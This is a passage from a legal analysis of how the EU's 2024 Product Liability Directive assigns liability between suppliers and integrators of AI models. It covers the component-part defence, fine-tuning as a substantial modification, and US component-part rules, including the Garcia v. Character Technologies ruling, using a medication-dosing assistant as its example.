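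A component maker should not be able to establish the defence just by printing "not for scooters" on the box. In his introduction to *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025), Clemens Danda warned that manufacturers might limit their liability too far by defining a product's intended purpose narrowly. He saw a tension with Article 7, which also takes foreseeable use into account. A stated purpose is better evidence for the defence if the component maker also explains the technical limit, such as the maximum temperature, so that the product's manufacturer can design around it.

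On the most generous reading, the defence would excuse a component maker whose defect was only one of two causes. Suppose the cells have a faulty separator, the scooter's manufacturer has mounted them beside the motor, and the fire would not have happened without both mistakes. The cell maker admits the fault but argues that the scooter's defectiveness is also "attributable" to the scooter's design. The new wording allows this argument because it no longer refers to the component's own defect.

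The three readings agree in the first of these four situations and differ in the others:

| Situation | Only a rule of proof | Protection for an unsuitable part | Protection when there are two causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cells, unforeseeable use | Cell maker not liable | Cell maker not liable | Cell maker not liable |
| Cells unsafe only in a foreseeable but unsuitable position | Liable if the court finds the cells defective | Not liable | Not liable |
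| Faulty cells and a bad position, both necessary for the fire | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Cause of the fire unknown | Liable | Not liable, unless a presumption helps the claimant | Not liable, unless a presumption helps the claimant |

The exemption makes most sense if it protects the maker of a part that was unsuitable for the finished product. This reading gives the defence a practical effect, fits Schmidt-Kessel's explanation and leaves the component maker liable for its own mistakes. Excusing every component maker that can point to a second cause would deprive Article 8(1)(b) of much of its effect, because most dangerous components could do less harm in a better-designed product. Whichever reading a court adopts, the supplier would still have to prove the facts behind the defence.

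### Must the design be the only cause?

Section 4(1)(f) of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 Directive in the United Kingdom, expressly requires the defect to be "wholly attributable" to the design of the later product or to compliance with its producer's instructions. Article 118(f) of Italy's Consumer Code similarly requires the defect to be *interamente dovuto* (entirely due) to one of them. Article 1245-10 of the French Civil Code follows the Directive more closely and has no equivalent of "wholly", and neither does the German bill.

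A supplier could argue from these differences that the British and Italian legislators added the word because the Directive did not contain it, while a claimant could argue that they only made the Directive's meaning explicit. The Court of Justice did not decide the point when the European Commission challenged the British act in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), because that case concerned the separate defence for defects that nobody could yet have discovered. The question matters more under the 2024 Directive. Article 3 forbids national rules that diverge from the Directive in either direction, so a member state may keep "entirely" only if the Directive already has that meaning.

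The claimant's best authority is *Veedfald* (C-203/99, 2001). A Danish hospital flushed a donated kidney with a defective fluid, made by another hospital's dispensary, to prepare it for transplant. The fluid blocked an artery and made the kidney unusable. The hospitals' public owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation and had not made it for an economic purpose. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It held that Article 7 of the 1985 Directive listed the exemptions exhaustively and that courts must interpret them strictly.

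*Veedfald* did not concern components, but a strict interpretation of the defence would probably deny it to a supplier whose own defect contributed to the harm. The 2024 Directive's other rules support this reading. Recital 53 states that the injured person should be able to claim from both manufacturers when one integrates the other's defective component. Under Article 13(1), a defendant remains fully liable even if an outsider, such as a hacker, helped to cause the damage. Article 14 lets a firm that has paid seek recourse from the others, so the firms can dispute their shares without reducing the patient's claim.

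Courts must interpret exemptions strictly, but not so narrowly that they never apply. A component is in a sense always one cause, because there would have been no battery fire without the cells. The only sensible reading of "wholly" is therefore that no defect in the component itself contributed.

A court could test this by imagining the same product with a sound component. If the scooter would still have burned with properly made cells, the defect is due to the scooter's design. If not, the faulty separator contributed to the fire and the cell maker remains liable. This test is too generous to the cell maker where either mistake alone would have caused the fire, because it excuses the maker of cells that would have burned in any scooter. A strict court would therefore also ask whether the cells would have been safe in a well-designed scooter.

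### A model that is only inter-connected

Article 8(1)(b) covers a component that is integrated into a product or inter-connected with it, but Article 11(1)(f) mentions only integration. The German federal government's bill keeps this difference. Section 4(1) makes component makers liable in both cases, while the exemption in section 9(3) covers a component that somebody has "integrated". The notes to the bill do not explain the difference.

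Read literally, this could make the defence depend on how suppliers deliver their models. A supplier could use the defence if the integrator has downloaded its model and built it into the assistant, but might not be able to if it keeps the model on its own computers and a court regards the network connection as mere inter-connection. The claimant could add that the legislators knew the difference, because the definition of manufacturer's control lists integration and inter-connection separately, and that *Veedfald* requires a strict reading.

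A supplier does not lose the component-part defence merely because it can still update its model. Wagner considers it a basic principle of the new Directive that liability follows control. This is a policy argument for denying the defence to the supplier of a hosted model, who can still correct the model after a customer has launched a product. But Article 11(2) already deals with continuing control. It limits only the exemption for defects that arise after a product has reached the market, and does not mention the component-part defence.

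The omission of inter-connected components looks more like loose drafting than a deliberate choice. Article 11(1)(f) refers to component makers under Article 8(1)(b), which covers both integrated and inter-connected components. Recital 36 also refers only to a manufacturer that "integrates" a defective component when it explains why both manufacturers are liable, and nobody would conclude from this that an inter-connected component creates no such liability. Schmidt-Kessel treated the defence as available to the provider of a related service that operates with the product manufacturer's consent. A model that answers every question a patient asks is also integrated into the assistant in the ordinary sense of the word, wherever it runs. A supplier of a hosted model can therefore probably use the defence.

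### The component as a product in its own right

The claimant might still try to avoid the defence by suing the supplier under Article 8(1)(a) as the manufacturer of a defective product, although this route would leave the defence with little purpose. Under Article 4(1), a product remains a product even after being integrated into another. The claimant could also cite the German federal government, which noted that the maker of a component that is itself a product does not escape liability merely because the component has become part of something else.

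That note is less helpful than it looks, because the government derived this liability from section 4(1) of its bill, the rule on components, and the exemption in section 9(3) applies to that rule. The structure of Article 8 also favours the supplier. Its first paragraph extends the manufacturer's liability under point (a) to defective components that entered the product within that manufacturer's control. This makes sense if point (a) refers to the maker of the finished product and point (b) to the maker of the part.

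The history supports the same conclusion, since the 1985 Directive treated component makers as producers and let all of them rely on Article 7(f). Nothing in the recitals suggests that the legislators wanted to reserve the defence for providers of related services.

A claim against the supplier does seem to need Article 8(1)(a) if a patient connects a model of their own choice to the assistant. Recital 36 still allows such a claim if the model counts as a product, but Article 8(1)(b) cannot support it, because that provision requires the integrator's control. The supplier may therefore have to answer a claim under Article 8(1)(a) without the component-part defence. This is strange, because the supplier had no more influence over the assistant's design than if the integrator had chosen the model. A court could avoid this result by applying the defence by analogy, but *Veedfald* makes that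 difficult.

Even when a claimant can rely on Article 8(1)(a), they must prove that the model was defective in its own right and caused the injury. A supplier of a sound model can still dispute this. Losing the defence would mainly hurt a supplier when a court finds the model defective for a foreseeable but unsuitable use, or when the supplier built a dangerous model to the integrator's order.

### When the claimant sues an importer

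If a supplier is established outside the EU, the patient may sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. But Article 11(1)(f) mentions only the component's manufacturer. On a literal reading, an American supplier could avoid liability by proving that the assistant's design was to blame, while its European importer would still be liable for the same model.

Denying importers and representatives the manufacturer's defences would defeat the purpose of making them liable. Wagner explains their liability by the need to give victims somebody within the EU who can be made to pay damages. They stand in for the manufacturer, so there is no reason to make them liable for more than the manufacturer would be. The German government's bill largely avoids the problem by making them liable "like the manufacturer", which suggests that they may also use the manufacturer's defences. Courts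 in other countries may have to reach the same result by interpretation.

### How much have courts decided?

The Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 7(f) in the four decades since the 1985 Directive. It took a strict approach in *Veedfald*, but that case concerned other exemptions. The Stuttgart court applied a rule of contract law that does not bind an injured third party. Neither judgment decides when a finished product's design relieves a component maker of liability.

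German writing on the reform offers little more. The notes to the government's bill only restate the defence, and Schmidt-Kessel discusses it without citing a judgment. Wagner cites a legal commentary, not a case, when he limits component makers' liability to their own part. This suggests that no leading decision has shaped the debate, though French, Italian or other national courts may have applied the old rule.

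One likely reason is that injured people usually sue the company whose name is on the product. That company is liable for defective components anyway, so the claimant gains little from a second defendant unless the first cannot pay. The two firms then argue about the component between themselves, often under their contract, as happened in Stuttgart.

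## Whose defect is it when the model is integrated unchanged?

There is little case law on the component-part defence, so the best way to judge its scope is to apply it to particular failures. The dosing assistant can fail in at least five ways while the model's weights stay as the supplier delivered them. In each case, the patient takes a dose several times too high and sues both the supplier and the integrator. The supplier avoids liability if the model was not defective, if the model did not make the assistant defective, or if the danger is due to the assistant's design. The table assumes a strict reading of the defence, which makes it unavailable to a supplier if a defect in its own model contributed to the harm.

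| What went wrong | Was the model defective? | Did it make the assistant defective? | Does the assistant's design account for the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator's instructions to the model omit kidney disease | No, if the model followed them | No | Yes |
| The integrator's drug table is out of date | No, if the model reproduced the table correctly | No | Yes, if every copy of the assistant uses that table |
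| The integrator switched off a filter that would have blocked the dose | Probably not, if the filter was usable | Probably not | Yes |
| The supplier's terms forbid dosing advice | The ban does not decide this | Only if a defect in the model led to the wrong dose | Yes, if the integrator ignored a limit that the supplier had explained |
| The model states a false dose in ordinary use | Disputed | Yes, if the model was defective and nothing caught the error | Disputed |

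### Poor instructions and an outdated table

Suppose the integrator instructs the model to calculate the dose from body weight and the latest blood test but does not mention kidney disease, which slows the removal of many medicines from the body. A patient with failing kidneys then receives the normal dose. The supplier hardly needs the defence here, because the model did what the integrator asked. The patient could argue that a good model would have asked about kidney disease unprompted. But a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists, and the integrator, as a firm that sells dosing advice, should know which questions a pharmacist would ask.

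The supplier's position is much weaker if the instructions were right and the model did not follow them. For example, the integrator might have instructed the model to refer every patient with kidney disease to a doctor, but in one conversation out of 300 it named a dose anyway. Suppliers sell their models expecting customers to steer them with written instructions, so a customer's reliance on those instructions is foreseeable. The fifth case raises the same question of whether one failure in 300 is a defect.

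*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draws a distinction that helps with the outdated table. In a product that combines document retrieval with a generative model, it counts the part made up of trained parameters as an AI model, but not the part that fetches data. The paper uses this distinction to allocate duties under the AI Act, but it also suits liability. If the maximum dose of a medicine was halved in March and the integrator's table dates from January, the defect is in the integrator's part of the assistant.

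A model is not unsafe merely because it fails to warn that its customer's documents conflict with its training data, though such a warning would be welcome. The patient might argue that the training data contained the new maximum, so a sound model would have flagged the conflict. That would require a model that sometimes overrides its customer's documents. Integrators use retrieval precisely because training data goes out of date, and in most products a model that relied on its training data over a current table would be more dangerous.

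The old table counts as part of the assistant's design if every patient's assistant uses it. If an update failed on only one pharmacy's server, the design was fine and Article 11(1)(f) does not apply. The model's supplier still avoids liability, because the table was not its component. But if the table was correct and the model took the figure from the wrong row, the error was in the model.

### A safety filter that the integrator switched off

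In the third case, the supplier provides a filter that blocks any dose above the published maximum. The integrator switches it off because it also blocks the unusually high doses that a few patients need. A patient then receives a dose that the filter would have stopped.

The Supreme Court of Tennessee considered a similar problem in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), which concerned a line of metal presses at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. According to the court, Komatsu had fitted each press with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when anything breaks it. Another company designed the line to the factory owner's specifications and put a robot in the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. A worker reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed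 the first worker's hand.

The federal trial court rejected the worker's claim against Komatsu. It found that the presses had not been unreasonably dangerous when they left the factory, and that Komatsu was not liable for the whole line unless the presses themselves were defective. On appeal, the federal judges asked the Tennessee court whether state law contained such a rule for component makers. The Tennessee court confirmed that it did, but did not decide the worker's case.

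The model supplier is in much the same position as Komatsu, because it delivered a component with working protection, which someone else's design removed. If the integrator switched the filter off itself, the supplier can attribute the defect to the assistant's design. If the integrator asked the supplier to switch it off, the supplier can also point to the integrator's instructions.

The comparison fails if the filter was never usable. A filter that blocks every dose protects nobody in a dosing product, and a supplier that sells to medical firms must expect all of them to switch it off. The patient can also argue that the model was unsafe as delivered if the supplier ships it with the filter off and mentions the filter only deep in the documentation. The supplier's safest course is therefore to leave the filter on, let customers adjust its limits, and explain what can happen without it.

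### What can a usage policy achieve?

Many suppliers publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model. Suppose the policy forbids dosing advice that no doctor has reviewed, and the integrator accepts the policy but builds the assistant anyway. The policy cannot limit the supplier's liability to the patient, but it can still affect the outcome as evidence, because Article 7(2)(a) of the 2024 Directive requires a court to consider a product's presentation and instructions for use.

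The supplier would first argue that the use was not reasonably foreseeable. Recital 46 partly supports this, because it extends foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a breach of contract is arguably not lawful. But that recital explains a presumption about obvious malfunctions and was probably not written with licence terms in mind. Recital 31 is more favourable to claimants, since it includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. It is quite predictable that a small firm would build a health product on a general model even if the licence terms forbid it.

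The supplier's conduct may also undermine the ban. A court will give it little weight if the supplier advertises the model's scores in medical exams or presents healthcare firms as model customers. A supplier that hosts the model and notices thousands of dosing questions from one account can hardly call the use unforeseeable if it keeps selling access. The supplier of a downloaded model usually cannot see such questions, but this gives it limited protection, because the test is what it could reasonably have foreseen, not what it actually knew.

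A policy helps the supplier more if it explains its restrictions. An engineer cannot tell from "No medical use" what could go wrong. A more useful notice would state that the model sometimes confuses units, so separate software must recalculate any dose before a patient sees it. An integrator that ignores this notice has made a design decision despite a known limit, like the scooter manufacturer that ignored the battery cells' temperature limit.

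Even a good notice does not excuse a defect that would also be dangerous in permitted uses. Suppose the policy allows customers to summarise package leaflets for patients, and the model regularly turns micrograms into milligrams in those summaries. The supplier then cannot blame the forbidden use when the model makes the same mistake in the dosing assistant.

### Is a known tendency to err a defect?

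The fifth case is the hardest because the integrator has made none of the mistakes described so far. Its instructions cover kidney disease, its leaflets are current, the filter is on and the supplier's terms allow the use. The leaflet gives this patient's dose as 2.5 milligrams, but the model gives an unqualified answer of 10. The filter does not block the figure because some other patients take 10 milligrams.

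Suppliers and integrators both know that language models occasionally produce such answers. They disagree about whether this tendency is a defect in the model or a property the integrator must design around, as an engineer allows for a sensor's limited accuracy. In *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) treats how the law should handle error in systems with unpredictable results as an open question. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, likewise asked Bertuzzi what safety people should be entitled to expect of a program that learns by itself.

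The supplier's strongest argument is that it sold a general-purpose part, documented its limits and did not know what the integrator would build. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that duties should depend partly on who controls a risk and who can foresee it. A model's developer can foresee generic risks such as disinformation or toxic content, while the integrator determines the intended use. The paper concerns regulatory duties, not compensation, but a supplier could make the same argument about a defect. It could not have tested its model on every medicine, unit and kind of patient its customers might choose.

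Hacker (2022) argued that the liability rules for high-risk AI should apply to foundation models only in specific high-risk uses. The 2024 Directive contains no such rule, so a supplier can use his argument only as a reason to interpret "defective" narrowly. The argument helps less when the use is as risky as dosing.

The supplier can also argue from cost. According to Wagner, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decides whether a design is defective by weighing the product's risks against the cost of making it safer, and the English High Court tended towards the same approach before Brexit. No supplier can yet offer a general model that never states a falsehood, however much it spends. The integrator could cheaply have had an ordinary calculator work out the dose and withheld the model's answer if the two figures differed. Wagner considers a comparison of costs and benefits unavoidable for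 design defects, but France's Cour de cassation has refused to weigh them for medicines, so a French court may be less receptive to this argument.

Article 7(2)(b), on reasonably foreseeable use, is the most useful provision for the patient. Questions about medicines are among the most predictable uses of a general language model, even if the supplier has never heard of this assistant. Article 7(2)(d) adds the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use together with the model. This covers, for example, an integrator's software that adds so many leaflets to each question that the model becomes less accurate. It helps the patient less when the other software did not influence the error, because it concerns only the effect of other products on the model.

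The patient can also cite recital 31, which treats a list of all conceivable side effects as an inadequate warning. A notice that "the model can make mistakes" looks much like such a list. The supplier could reply that a patient can do little with a warning, whereas an engineer can use one to build a safer product. That is a good reply if the supplier gave precise information about when and how often the model fails, but not if it gave only a general disclaimer.

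Recital 32 gives the patient only limited support. Its rule on products that develop unexpected behaviour follows from a passage about products that continue to learn after release, which a model with fixed weights does not do. The supplier could also argue that occasional false answers are to be expected. But a supplier that knew of the problem cannot use the separate exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered. The recital also recognises a legitimate expectation that manufacturers design software to prevent hazardous behaviour.

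Arguments about control do not settle whose defect it is either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats a product built on someone else's foundation model as a stack of layers and would assign liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. On this view, owning the finished system does not make the integrator responsible for layers it cannot control. The integrator cannot repair the weights, which favours the patient's claim against the supplier, but it does control whether an unchecked number reaches a patient, so the same reasoning also supports a claim against the integrator.

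The supplier and the integrator may both have failed to test the combined system properly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, cites a finding that more than 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system. An integrator that relies on the supplier's tests therefore probably learns little about its own product. The supplier can call this a failure of the integrator's design, and the patient can answer that the supplier should have foreseen it.

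Whose defect it is should depend on the kind of error. Rare mistakes at a rate the supplier has measured and disclosed look like a property of the part. If the documentation reports one wrong dose in 1,000 under realistic conditions, an integrator that expects 20,000 recommendations a day must expect about 20 wrong ones. Showing them to patients without a check is the integrator's design decision. If the true rate is instead one in 50, about 400 doses a day will be wrong, and the integrator will have designed its safeguards for a better model than the one it received. The integrator is in the same position if the model makes a systematic error that the documentation does not mention, such as always misreading one common abbreviation.

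Disclosure alone cannot settle whether a model is defective, because a supplier could then sell a very unreliable model to medical firms as long as it disclosed the problems. The public's safety expectations set a minimum that a specification cannot lower. It is uncertain where that minimum lies for a component that the public never uses on its own, and courts may well look at what comparable models achieve.

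The court also needs such a comparison to apply the defence, because it has to imagine the assistant with a sound model in place of the supplier's. If every comparable model would eventually have stated a false dose, the danger comes from the missing check and the supplier should win. If other models read such leaflets reliably and this one often did not, the model contributed to the harm, and on a strict reading the defence fails even though the integrator should have added a check. Article 7(3) does not prevent this comparison, because it only bars a court from finding a product defective *solely* because a better one exists.

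As models improve, suppliers will find it harder to argue that errors are inevitable. A failure rate that seemed normal for a model released in 2024 may be far higher than the public should have to accept from one released in 2027.

### When the supplier helps to design the assistant

A court that interprets the exemption in Article 11(1)(f) strictly should let a supplier rely only on design decisions that the integrator made itself. The article contains no exception for a supplier that helped design the finished product. Read literally, it would let a supplier blame "the design of that product" even if the supplier's own engineers had written the assistant's instructions, chosen its documents and advised against a dose check. That reading cannot be right, because the design would no longer lie outside the supplier's sphere of risk. In the Stuttgart coolant case, too, it mattered that the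 carmaker alone had chosen the flange that leaked.

It is less clear how much a supplier can help with integration before it becomes liable. Most suppliers publish sample code and guides, and some send engineers to work with important customers. American law has dealt with this question in detail. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability summarizes the law, and many courts follow it. Under section 5, a component seller is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the seller "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration makes the product defective.

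Under the official comments, which the Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted along with the rule, a seller participates substantially if, for example, it designs a component to perform specifically as part of the product, helps to change the product so that it can accept the component, or plays a large role in choosing the component that suits the product best. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough. By this standard, a model supplier could explain how to format requests without risking liability. It would face a much greater risk if its engineers decided which of its models should recommend doses and rebuilt the assistant's software around that model.

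The American rule rests on the argument that it would be unjust and inefficient to make the seller of a sound component scrutinise products it had no part in developing, since it would need expertise in every customer's business. Model suppliers would welcome this argument, but the rule has limits that matter for AI. *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article that supports section 5, accepts that a seller may lose its protection if it knows much more than the manufacturer about the risks of a particular use. A large supplier often knows far more about its model's weaknesses than a small integrator does. The protection also requires a sound component, which under the California jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* means one without defects in manufacture, design or warnings. American law therefore also leaves open whether a model's tendency to err is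 a defect.

In the United States, participating in the integration can make the seller of a sound component liable, whereas Article 8(1)(b) of the 2024 Directive requires the component to be defective. A supplier that designs a bad integration around a good model could therefore be liable in Tennessee but not under that provision. Wagner also argues that a business does not become a product's manufacturer merely by providing services during its development. A European court could narrow the gap with US law by finding the model defective for the use its supplier recommended. Otherwise the patient would need a fault-based claim against the supplier for its bad advice.

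### The component-part claim against Google

At least one American court has applied these rules to a language model, at an early stage of a lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The defendants included the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked on LaMDA, a conversational language model. Garcia claimed that Google was liable as the manufacturer of a component of the app.

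The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed that claim to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* on 21 May 2025. At this stage the court had to take Garcia's allegations as true and decide only whether they could support liability. It held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. For foundation models, this would distinguish a company that publishes its research methods from one that supplies a model.

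The court also found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. It relied on the allegation that Google had provided cloud infrastructure and specialised chips without which the app "wouldn't be a product". The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which had led the boy to read too much into its words.

The court's reasoning on participation is open to question. It distinguished an earlier Florida case, *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, in which designing seats together with the carmaker did not by itself make the seat maker a substantial participant. Supplying computing power seems further removed from a product's design than joint work on its seats. If supplying it were enough, almost every supplier of a hosted model would be participating in the design of its customers' products. However, the allegations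 against Google went well beyond ordinary hosting, and the court considered them together.

Google rejected the ruling. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) reports its spokesperson's statement that the company had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or to reopen the proceedings for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling shows that a component-part claim over a language model can survive a motion to dismiss in Florida, but the court never decided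 whether Google had supplied a component or whether the model was defective.

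## What changes when the integrator fine-tunes the model?

An integrator that fine-tunes a model changes its weights, so the supplier can argue that the model inside the assistant is no longer the one it delivered. This gives the supplier a second way to avoid liability, besides the component-part defence. Under Article 8(2) of the EU's 2024 Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

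Suppose the integrator of the dosing assistant fine-tunes the model on 8,000 clinical notes from a hospital. The notes show how specialists choose doses for inpatients whose blood the ward tests every day. The fine-tuned model recommends a similar dose for a patient at home, who suffers internal bleeding.

Article 8(2) adds little to the patient's claim against the integrator, which is liable for the whole assistant anyway. It helps the supplier more, because the supplier can now argue that the assistant contains the integrator's model rather than the supplier's. But Article 8(2) does not expressly release the original manufacturer. The supplier's work remains in the fine-tuned model, and even raw materials count as components under Article 4(4). The supplier can therefore still be liable if the original model had a defect that survived the fine-tuning and made the assistant unsafe.

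### The test for a substantial modification

Article 4(18) covers only modifications made after the product has reached the market. An integrator's fine-tuning of a released model is therefore a modification, but the supplier's own training before release is not. The court must then check whether product safety law sets a threshold for when a modification is substantial, and it applies the Directive's own test only if there is none.

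Several laws could supply the threshold:

| Law | What it covers | When a change crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products | The initial risk assessment did not foresee it, it alters the hazard or raises the risk, and consumers did not make it for their own use |
| Medical Device Regulation | Products that their maker intends for a medical purpose | It alters the intended purpose, or may affect compliance with the regulation |
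| AI Act | AI systems | The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| The 2024 Directive's own test | Products for which safety law has no threshold | The manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change in performance, purpose or type, and the change alters the hazard, adds one or raises the risk |

A conformity assessment is the check that a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on sale. Ampovska, in *From user to manufacturer*, relies on the first two laws for medical AI and concludes that the Directive's own test never applies there. Hacker and Holweg prefer the AI Act's definition because a specific law takes precedence over a general one. They also want to use the same concept to determine who has duties under the AI Act and who is liable as a manufacturer.

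Neither answer suits a foundation model that an integrator has just downloaded. The supplier offers it to firms rather than consumers and does not intend it for a medical purpose. The AI Act's conformity assessment applies to high-risk AI systems, and a model on its own is not an AI system. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge the gap and fill it by analogy. Without an analogy, a court would have to use the Directive's own test. The choice may matter less than it seems, since Ampovska points out that this test and the General Product Safety Regulation share the same core.

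In her main example, which is an easier case, a hospital buys an AI system that detects nodules in lung scans and is intended by its manufacturer for the general population. The hospital retrains it on 5,000 of its own scans, mostly from elderly patients, and the system then misses a nodule in a 72-year-old. Ampovska considers the hospital a manufacturer because the retraining was not foreseen in the original risk assessment and the risk increased. By contrast, a doctor who uses the unchanged system for an unapproved purpose has not modified it.

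Fine-tuning the dosing assistant's model clearly changes its performance, and arguably its purpose, since it turns a general model into one specialised for dosing. It also increases the hazard if the original model usually referred such patients to a doctor and the new one gives them inpatient doses. The integrator cannot rely on the small size of its dataset, because even light fine-tuning can make a model behave worse in unexpected ways, as Hacker and Holweg stress.

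The outcome is less clear if fine-tuning makes the assistant safer for most patients but more dangerous for a few. Hacker and Holweg would call a change insubstantial if it improves the model in several respects and worsens it in only one, provided that the improvements matter most for the model's purpose. The wording of Article 4(18) leaves little room for such balancing, because one new hazard is enough to make a change substantial.

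According to Ampovska, the European Justice Forum wanted the German act to require a significant new hazard or a significant increase in risk, so that minor updates would not count. The German government's bill does not contain this qualification. Germany could hardly have added it, since the Directive forbids more lenient national rules.

Under Article 17(1)(b), a substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period for claims. It can bring an old model under the new law, too. If the supplier published weights in 2025 and the integrator released a substantially modified version of them in 2027, that version is a new product under the 2024 Directive.

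### Can a supplier foresee every adaptation?

Suppliers sell foundation models for other firms to adapt, so their risk assessments should be expected to cover fine-tuning. If the supplier foresaw the integrator's change, the change is not substantial under the Directive's test, and the integrator does not become the model's manufacturer.

This gives suppliers conflicting incentives. A broad risk assessment helps them with their own updates, but it makes a customer's fine-tuning less likely to count as a substantial modification, which leaves the supplier as the only manufacturer of the model. A supplier that wants its customers to take over liability would do better to write as little as possible about how they might change the model.

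A court can limit this effect by asking how precisely the supplier foresaw the change. A statement that customers may fine-tune the model covers almost every adaptation without assessing the danger of any. A supplier that examined whether fine-tuning on medical records might lead the model to recommend doses without the usual cautions has foreseen what the integrator did. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

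The wording also matters when the assessment does not mention medical use. Article 4(18) requires that the manufacturer did not foresee the change in its assessment, not that the change was unforeseeable. A supplier therefore seems to benefit from carelessly leaving a foreseeable use out of its assessment. Recital 39 does not mention foresight and treats any change to a product's risk profile as substantial, but a recital cannot override the article.

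The omission may still count against the supplier, because a court deciding whether the original model was defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use, whatever the supplier wrote down. The patient could argue that a model sold for fine-tuning should keep its basic safeguards when a customer trains it on ordinary medical notes. If it loses them too easily, it may have been defective from the start. Hacker and Holweg also note that developers can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations.

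### Does a licence to modify amount to consent?

Article 8(2) applies only if the modification takes place outside the manufacturer's control. For a fine-tuned model, the relevant manufacturer is the model's supplier, because its product is the one being modified. Under Article 4(5), the supplier has control if it makes, authorises or consents to the change, or if it can still supply updates.

A supplier that fine-tunes models on its own platform almost certainly has control over the modification. The integrator uploads its notes and chooses some settings, but the supplier's software trains the model. The integrator therefore does not become the model's manufacturer under Article 8(2), however much the model has changed. The definition of control does not require the supplier to know what the training data contain, so it makes no difference if the supplier never read the notes. Terms that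 forbid medical data would not help the supplier much either, because it would still have carried out the training.

Downloaded weights are harder to classify. The integrator trains the model on its own machines, and the supplier may never learn of it. But the weights' licence allows anyone to modify them, so on a literal reading the supplier has authorised the change.

The German bill offers some support for this literal reading. The federal government avoided the usual German words for "authorise" and "consent" because in German law they refer only to formal legal acts. It chose *Einverständnis* (agreement), which needs no particular legal form. If informal agreement is enough, express written permission would seem to be enough too.

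Under Recital 18, making a connection technically possible does not by itself amount to consent. This helps the supplier only indirectly, because the recital concerns components rather than modifications, and a licence goes further than making something possible. Still, the recital's example of real consent is a maker of smart home appliances that agrees to let another firm supply updates for them. That maker knows what it has agreed to, while a supplier that publishes a licence does not know who will use it or for what.

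The supplier can also draw a comparison with physical products. The owner of a chair can saw off its legs without asking the manufacturer, but copyright law often requires permission to change someone else's software. A clause permitting modification may therefore give the user only the freedom that a chair's owner already has, and it would be odd if this clause made the software maker responsible for the result.

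The better view is that consent must concern a particular modification, or at least a particular partner's project. A supplier that reviews and approves the integrator's training plan has consented, while one that only publishes a standard licence has not. If every general licence counted as consent, suppliers of open-weight models would keep control, in the legal sense, over changes by thousands of strangers whom they cannot stop, and Article 8(2) would rarely apply to those models. But the words "authorises or consents" are broad, and a court could easily decide otherwise. Hacker and Holweg do not settle the point, because they assume the original provider no longer has any control over the modified model.

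A ban on medical use could therefore help the supplier of downloaded weights. The model is still a component of the assistant, but the ban makes it hard to claim that the supplier consented to fine-tuning for medical use.

The ability to supply updates could still give the supplier control, although the integrator would have to download each new version and repeat its fine-tuning. Recital 51 suggests that this possibility is too remote, because it treats installation as beyond the manufacturer's control if the product's owner fails to install an update. However, that passage is about security updates, and recital 19 mentions only the ability to supply updates, not to install them.

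### A defect that arose later

The supplier of downloaded weights may not need Article 8(2). Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This exemption applies whether or not the later change was substantial, so the supplier can rely on it if the original model gave safe answers and fine-tuning on the inpatient notes made them dangerous.

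The claimant could reply that "the product" in this exemption means the assistant, which was already dangerous when the integrator launched it. Recital 50 makes this reading unlikely, because it refers to the time when manufacturers themselves "placed the product on the market", and the supplier placed only the model on it. A more serious objection is that the model had the weakness from the start and the fine-tuning merely exposed it.

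Article 11(2) removes the exemption for defects that arose after release if the defect is due to software, a related service, missing safety updates or a substantial modification, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A supplier that fine-tuned the model on its own platform therefore cannot rely on the argument that the defect arose after release. The German federal government explains the rule on the ground that manufacturers can prevent defects even after the product has left production.

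The component-part defence survives, since Article 11(2) derogates only from point (c). The form of fine-tuning therefore has different effects on the supplier's possible arguments:

| How the integrator fine-tunes | Can Article 8(2) make it the model's manufacturer? | Can the supplier argue that the defect arose later? | Can the supplier use the component-part defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On downloaded weights, if the licence is not consent | Yes, if the change is substantial | Yes | Yes |
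| On downloaded weights, if the licence is consent | No | No | Yes |
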